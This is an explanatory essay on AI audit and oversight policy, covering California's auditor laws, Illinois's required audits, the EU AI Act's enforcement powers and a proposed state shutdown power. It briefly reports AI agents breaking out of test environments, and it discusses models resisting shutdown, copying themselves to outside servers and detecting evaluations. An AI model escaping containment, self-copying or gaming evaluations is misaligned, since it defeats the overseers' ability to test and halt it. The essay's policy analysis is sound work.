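OpenAI's own board decides what to do when an outside evaluator finds a flaw in one of its safety cases. Lawmakers have begun to give outsiders a say, though most of their early work concerns who may audit AI rather than who may stop it. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The European Commission has been able to restrict the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2026.

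### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. They regulate the people who sell audits but do not require AI companies to buy one. Under the enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), no one has to undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in the state. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

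California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, auditors must register before they sell or carry out "covered" audits, which examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

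SB 813 creates a higher, optional tier of auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO). To become one, an auditor must satisfy the agency that it can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with the necessary expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons including conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity. IVO status is accreditation, and California's law has provided for its withdrawal from the start. Neither law creates a certificate for AI models.

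Registration alone is much weaker evidence of quality than IVO status. According to a law firm's summary of the two laws on Mondaq, an auditor must submit its contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and a written operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. The auditor must then display its registration number in its advertising, which customers could easily mistake for a sign that the state has assessed the auditor's skill.

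On 18 September Newsom brought the deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and to start the registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, expects requirements to follow and predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit", according to MLex (2026).

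### Who pays the auditor, and who sees the results

SB 813 lets an independent verification organization (IVO) charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This stops an AI company in California from openly paying for a pass, but the company can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, as factories in Gujarat could.

AB 1405 has stricter rules on conflicts of interest, with one notable gap. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the client within the past 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with a client until a year after the audit. The enacted version only forbids them to seek or accept such a job during the audit. AI companies pay very well, and an auditor who hopes to join a client can apply as soon as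 the audit ends.

According to Mondaq, the audit report must describe the audit's scope, results and limits, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must keep its records for at least ten years, so an investigator could consult them after an accident. However, the law requires the auditor to give the report to the client, and a customer who wants to read it will usually have to ask the company.

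IVOs also have to report every year to the agency and the legislature. They must summarise their methods and disclose changes in their governance and funding, but SB 813 does not require them to report how many companies they assessed or how many had serious faults. Collecting those two numbers would take almost no effort, and they would help the agency decide which IVOs to examine first. An IVO that never found a serious fault might have careful clients, but the agency would have a reason to check.

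### The liability shield that disappeared

Much of the commentary on SB 813 describes versions that never became law. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists keep patient records, then replaced the whole text a month later with a plan for certifying AI. The attorney general would have appointed private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that no longer met the bodies' requirements.

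Certified developers would have received legal protection, but successive drafts weakened it. For example, a hacker might use a certified model to attack a hospital, and an injured patient might then sue the developer.

| Version | What the certificate or audit would do for the developer |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat the patient's claim |
| May 2025 | Make the court assume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the patient proves otherwise |
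| January 2026 | Nothing specific, because McNerney dropped the shield |
| Enacted in September 2026 | Count as evidence "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The law firm on Mondaq calls the exact meaning of the enacted wording unclear but suggests that an audit may count in a company's favour. Because the clause does not specify which side an audit helps, a patient's lawyer might also use one to show that the developer knew about a weakness and did not fix it. Cautious companies may therefore avoid commissioning audits or press auditors to word their findings mildly.

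A late amendment to SB 813 changed what a covered audit examines. Audits were originally meant to test whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security under state law. They now examine the company's internal controls, so passing one does not mean that the model is safe. The same is true of a management certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001. SB 813 also requires the agency to accept existing audits that meet its requirements, and the law firm names ISO 42001 as a possible example. IVOs still have to show that they can assess the risks of a model itself, so a customer should check whether an IVO assessed the model or the company's controls.

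The final version passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and met no opposition in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The California Senate Rules Committee's earlier analysis, *SB 813* (2026), names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, as the source of the bill. Fathom and its allies got official recognition for IVOs but lost the legal protection that would have given developers a strong reason to hire IVOs.

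### Compulsory audits in Illinois and a trial in Connecticut

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, but its definition of a competent auditor is minimal. A developer can pay for a thorough examination or, to comply as cheaply as possible, look for the least demanding auditor who fits the definition. Either way, it will be able to tell customers that it passed the audit required by law.

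California will soon have accreditation for AI auditors, although it won't make audits compulsory. Illinois will require audits with little accreditation of the auditors, but it could fill that gap by accepting only those who meet California's criteria for IVOs or similar ones of its own. California's criteria are due in May 2027, before the first Illinois audits.

Connecticut has chosen to pilot IVOs. A small trial can answer questions that are hard to settle once a scheme covers a whole industry. For example, the state could have two IVOs assess the same model without seeing each other's work, or give them a model with planted faults. If the pilot only measures company participation and satisfaction, it will reveal little about whether the assessments find danger.

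The FRONTIER Act is still only a bill in Congress. A federal law could spare developers from complying with different rules in each state, but it could also override stricter state laws.

### Self-assessment and outside checks in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets different checks for different uses of AI. It classes some systems as "high-risk", including many that select job applicants or help to run an electricity grid. For most of these systems, the maker itself checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. These duties do not apply yet.

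Some high-risk systems must be assessed by a notified body, the kind of certifier that journalists tested with a fake hip implant. A system that identifies people from their faces or other physical features needs this assessment unless the maker has fully applied official technical standards. When AI is built into a product that already requires outside assessment, as many medical devices do, that product's certifier generally assesses the AI too. The maker usually chooses and pays the notified body, but a public authority assesses biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use.

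Under the EU AI Act, a notified body that assesses a biometric system can do more than read documents. It must run its own tests if the maker's tests don't satisfy it. Its certificate lasts at most four years, and a substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

Buyers will find it hard to tell these checks apart, because the CE mark itself looks the same whether the maker examined its own work or a notified body did. If a notified body did, its number follows the mark, but few people know to look for it.

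### The European Commission's power over the largest models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

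Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The developer cannot choose the Commission's experts or dismiss them for unfavourable findings. But the Commission decides case by case whether to test a model, so a model may reach the market with only the tests its developer carried out or arranged.

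A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Withdrawing its main model from Europe for a year might cost it more, so the fine alone may not always be enough to make a developer comply.

The table compares the European rules with California's laws and with the changes that California's government proposed in November 2026.

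| | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | California's November proposal | EU rules for high-risk systems | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted; the ban on unregistered auditors starts in 2029 | Recommendation only | Enacted but not yet applied | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who must undergo checks | Nobody | Large frontier developers | Makers of high-risk systems | Developers of these models |
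| Who does the checking | Registered auditors, some of them IVOs | Licensed IVOs | Usually the maker, sometimes a notified body | The developer, and the Commission or its experts if it decides to act |
| Who chooses and pays | The company | The company pays, and the state might choose | Usually the maker | The developer for its own tests, the Commission for its evaluations |
| What they examine | Internal controls, or risks if the company hires an IVO for that | Models and safety practices, from training to use | Quality management and technical documentation | Capabilities and systemic risks |
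| How the standard changes | Regular review by the agency, with no fixed dates | By state decision, with new guidance after each shutdown | New technical standards and amendments by the Commission | The Commission can change the threshold and guidance |
| What can follow a failure | No automatic penalty for the company; a dishonest auditor can lose its registration | Emergency shutdown; an IVO can lose its licence | Fines or removal from the market | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

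### A plan for compulsory audits in California

Newsom had already vetoed a bill requiring audits in 2024. That bill, SB 1047, would have made the largest developers undergo outside audits and build a "kill switch" into their models. In his veto message he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. The following year he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents but does not require anyone to verify what they publish.

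Newsom returned to the vetoed ideas after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In September, he ordered state agencies to consider whether developers should have to host IVOs in their laboratories and whether IVOs should verify the safety documents developers file. He also asked the agencies to consider a kill switch and a wider definition of the incidents developers must report.

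The Government Operations Agency answered in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, one of its aims is to make auditors assess risks accurately instead of performing "regulatory theater". The report proposes that the state set baseline standards and that large developers undergo independent testing at every stage, from training to use. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, have enough access to the models to apply them, and give the state their unredacted findings.

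That last proposal would solve a problem METR ran into at Anthropic, where the public had to take much of the reasoning on trust. A regulator could read the evidence behind the conclusion, while Anthropic could still keep commercially sensitive details from competitors. The state would need staff who understand the evidence and secure systems to store it.

The state would license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or skill. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state should consider choosing which evaluator each company uses. Given the results in Gujarat, California should not expect much from assignment alone. The plan would also fund a public computing centre through a surcharge on companies' audit fees. This makes sense only if audits are compulsory, because a surcharge would discourage companies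 from having voluntary ones.

Other parts of the plan would help the state learn about problems sooner. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state could also limit how AI is used to design more powerful AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use for automated research.

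These are all recommendations that the legislature would have to turn into law, and its members could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and says he will introduce AI safety legislation there. Anthropic said it was encouraging that the plan moves the discussion of independent evaluation forward.

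The plan covers only catastrophic risks and leaves out discrimination, lost jobs and harm to children's mental health. It argues that auditors who learn to test for catastrophes will make it easier to test for other harms. This seems true of some skills, such as getting access to a model and documenting a test, but a specialist in biological weapons has no particular advantage in spotting a biased hiring system.

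### An order to shut a model down

The proposed emergency power would work in stages. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic newspaper account, describes the preparation, and UA.News describes most of what would happen once the state acts:

1. The developer draws up a containment procedure with its cloud providers for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access.
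2. Independent testers check the procedure regularly, including whether a model can resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.
3. If something goes wrong, the developer has to contain it first. The state steps in only if the developer fails or refuses.
4. State officials may then order a halt if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
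5. The order takes effect at once. The developer can challenge it and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime.
6. Officials lift the order when the danger has passed. The state's emergency office investigates what happened and updates its safety guidance.

The last step triggers an update, but it comes after an emergency, when people may already have died. A developer's near misses should prompt the same kind of review.

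Legislators will have to decide how much evidence is enough. An order is worth giving when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost, so the break-even probability of disaster is

p = cost of the shutdown / harm if the disaster happens

If a week without a widely used model costs $2 billion and the disaster would cost $200 billion, officials should act once the probability of disaster reaches 1%, but few courts would call a 1% chance "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophe. A rule like California's might also have kept the 737 MAX flying after its first crash, when the FAA's assumptions implied only a small chance of another before the software fix.

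A low bar also carries risks. Hospitals and power companies may depend on the model, so shutting it down can also kill people, and officials might be tempted to use their authority for publicity or against a company they dislike. The least-restrictive rule could reduce these risks if legislators required stronger evidence for more restrictive measures. Disabling a model's internet access for two days might cost $20 million, which by the same formula would be justified at a probability of 1 in 10,000. Officials could take that step on a reasonable suspicion and need compelling evidence only for a full shutdown.

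The power is also limited by where a model runs. According to Al Bayan, the plan acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. These include models that developers let anyone download, and any copy that a thief or the model itself has moved. For those models, only a check before release can do much good.

### Private regulators that compete for customers

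Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts who advised on California's plan, had proposed a similar arrangement in 2019 with Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. They called it "regulatory markets". A government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Hadfield and Clark expected that competition would produce better and cheaper methods than a government department would invent, and that private regulators could pay enough to attract engineers.

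Companies might also choose the most lenient regulator. The government is supposed to prevent this by checking regulators' results and revoking licences. This works if it can measure results, but it mostly can't for rare disasters. Suppose the limit is one catastrophe per 1,000 model-years, and a careless regulator oversees ten models that each cause catastrophes at ten times that rate. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe in five years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so the careless regulator would probably still have a perfect record, and lower prices than its competitors.

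The government would therefore need other ways to compare private regulators, such as planted faults, repeat tests and reports of near misses. California's plan to receive unredacted findings would help. Having the state assign evaluators to companies would stop companies from shopping for lenient ones, but it would also end the competition for customers that Hadfield's idea relies on. The state could restore some of that competition by giving more work to the evaluators that proved most accurate, much as the Gujarat researchers paid accurate auditors more.

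In 2025, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposed a voluntary system of private governance. Government-approved bodies would certify developers that choose to take part, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that other people do with their models. He worries that courts would otherwise make AI policy case by case, years after the event, leaving developers unsure what the law requires. Early drafts of SB 813 followed a similar plan.

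The exchange attracts developers without compelling them, and a clear standard set in advance is better for everyone than guessing what a jury will decide. But the exchange also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to developers. A weak seal can already attract customers, and under Ball's proposal it would also save developers money on damages. If the certifier made a mistake, the people injured by a misused model would bear the losses. Under Ball's safeguards, reckless or deceitful developers lose the protection, and the government can revoke the licence of a certifier that overlooks violations. These safeguards depend on someone discovering the misconduct, and lawsuits are one of the main ways to make internal documents public.

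### Insurers in place of hired verifiers

An essay from the Institute for Law & AI argues that requiring AI developers to carry insurance is better than relying on verifiers they hire. A verifier collects its fee whether or not the model later does harm, while an insurer that misjudges a model has to pay for the harm. Boiler insurers have inspected their customers' boilers since the nineteenth century for this reason. Insurers can also charge careful developers less, which gives every developer a reason to improve, not just those close to failing a test.

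Insurance works less well for the disasters that most worry California. Suppose a $2 million examination would lower the chance of a $10 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. It would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the examination reduces the insurer's expected payout by only $1 million, so the insurer will skip it. Raising the limit helps only until claims exceed the insurer's assets, because a bankrupt insurer loses no more in a larger disaster.

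Insurers also need past claims to set prices, and frontier AI has had few. One fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, which is the kind of risk insurers try to avoid. Insurers pay only when a court would hold the developer responsible, so insurance does little for harms that nobody can trace to a particular model.

Lawmakers could combine insurance and verification. An insurer could choose the verifier and pay it with part of the developer's premium. The verifier would then have to satisfy a client that loses money when the verifier misses a fault. The state would still need its own tests for harm above the insurer's limit.

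### The case for gathering evidence first

Lawmakers could also gather evidence before they fix detailed requirements. Developers would describe their own safety practices, as SB 53 already requires, and the state would check whether the descriptions are true and the practices work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, stresses that California's choices in implementing SB 53 matter for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is also chief global affairs officer at Anthropic, an AI developer with a stake in such rules.

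Legislatures have good reasons to be cautious about writing specific tests into law. Next year's models may be able to detect today's tests, and changing the tests would then take another law. American mortgage regulators kept their outdated equations partly because the law made revision slow. It is also unclear which evaluations predict real misbehaviour, so a compulsory test could turn out to be useless and take companies' effort away from better work.

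But this approach needs a law that collects enough evidence, and SB 53 doesn't. Developers have to report incidents only if they involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so the law leaves out many near misses, including break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. If one loss of control in 50 led to a catastrophe, regulators who heard only about catastrophes would miss about 50 warnings before they learned of the problem. People who want strict rules now and people who want more evidence first should both support wider incident reporting, which the November plan includes.

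They will still disagree about how long to wait. Waiting for more evidence does little harm while the worst incidents are hacked websites, but it could do a lot if the next one is much worse. A sensible compromise would be to decide in advance which findings would lead to compulsory audits, so that nobody could put them off indefinitely by saying that more evidence is needed.

### When a check before release becomes a licence

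Several of the largest AI developers strongly opposed SB 1047, and similar objections apply to the November plan. Critics say that once an official can block a product's release, the developer needs permission for everything, whatever the requirement is called. The plan is not presented as a licensing scheme for AI models, but if its standards are compulsory and a model must pass verification before people may use it, failing verification would in practice mean being refused a licence.

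Delaying approval also harms people. A model that helps doctors find the right diagnosis can't save anyone until regulators approve it, and the patients who would have benefited never learn that the delay harmed them. Officials take the blame for approving a dangerous product but rarely for delaying a useful one, so they tend to be too cautious. An audit that costs $2 million is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue and ruinous for one with $20 million, so large developers might come to like the audit requirement.

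A shortage of evaluators would make the delays worse. If ten qualified teams each took six weeks per evaluation, they could complete about 87 a year. A dozen developers that each released a new version every month would need 144 a year. The state would have to exempt minor updates, accept quicker tests or let a queue build up.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how good the test is. Let u be the share of models that are unsafe, H the harm each would do, q the false-pass rate and D the cost of delaying each model. A check that stops every model it fails does more good than harm when

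u·(1 − q)·H > D

Suppose that one model in 100 would do $50 billion of harm and that delaying release for a test costs $200 million per model. A test that misses half of the dangerous models prevents an average of $250 million of harm per model checked, which justifies the delay. One that misses 80% prevents only $100 million, so the critics are right about it. The test breaks even at a false-pass rate of 60%. Nobody knows the real rate for tests of frontier models, and evaluation awareness is likely to raise it. Supporters of a release check therefore have a strong reason to measure how many planted faults evaluators catch before they make every developer wait for the result.

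The critics' argument is strongest for ordinary products that their makers can withdraw. A company can switch off a faulty chatbot it runs on its own servers, so an emergency power may be enough and cost much less than checking every version. Once a developer has let the public download a model, no order can recall it. Legislators could therefore require approval only for irreversible releases and for models above a stated level of dangerous capability. Other models could go on sale without approval, but with a duty to report incidents. Developers would then argue about where that level lies, and METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that there would be much room for disagreement.
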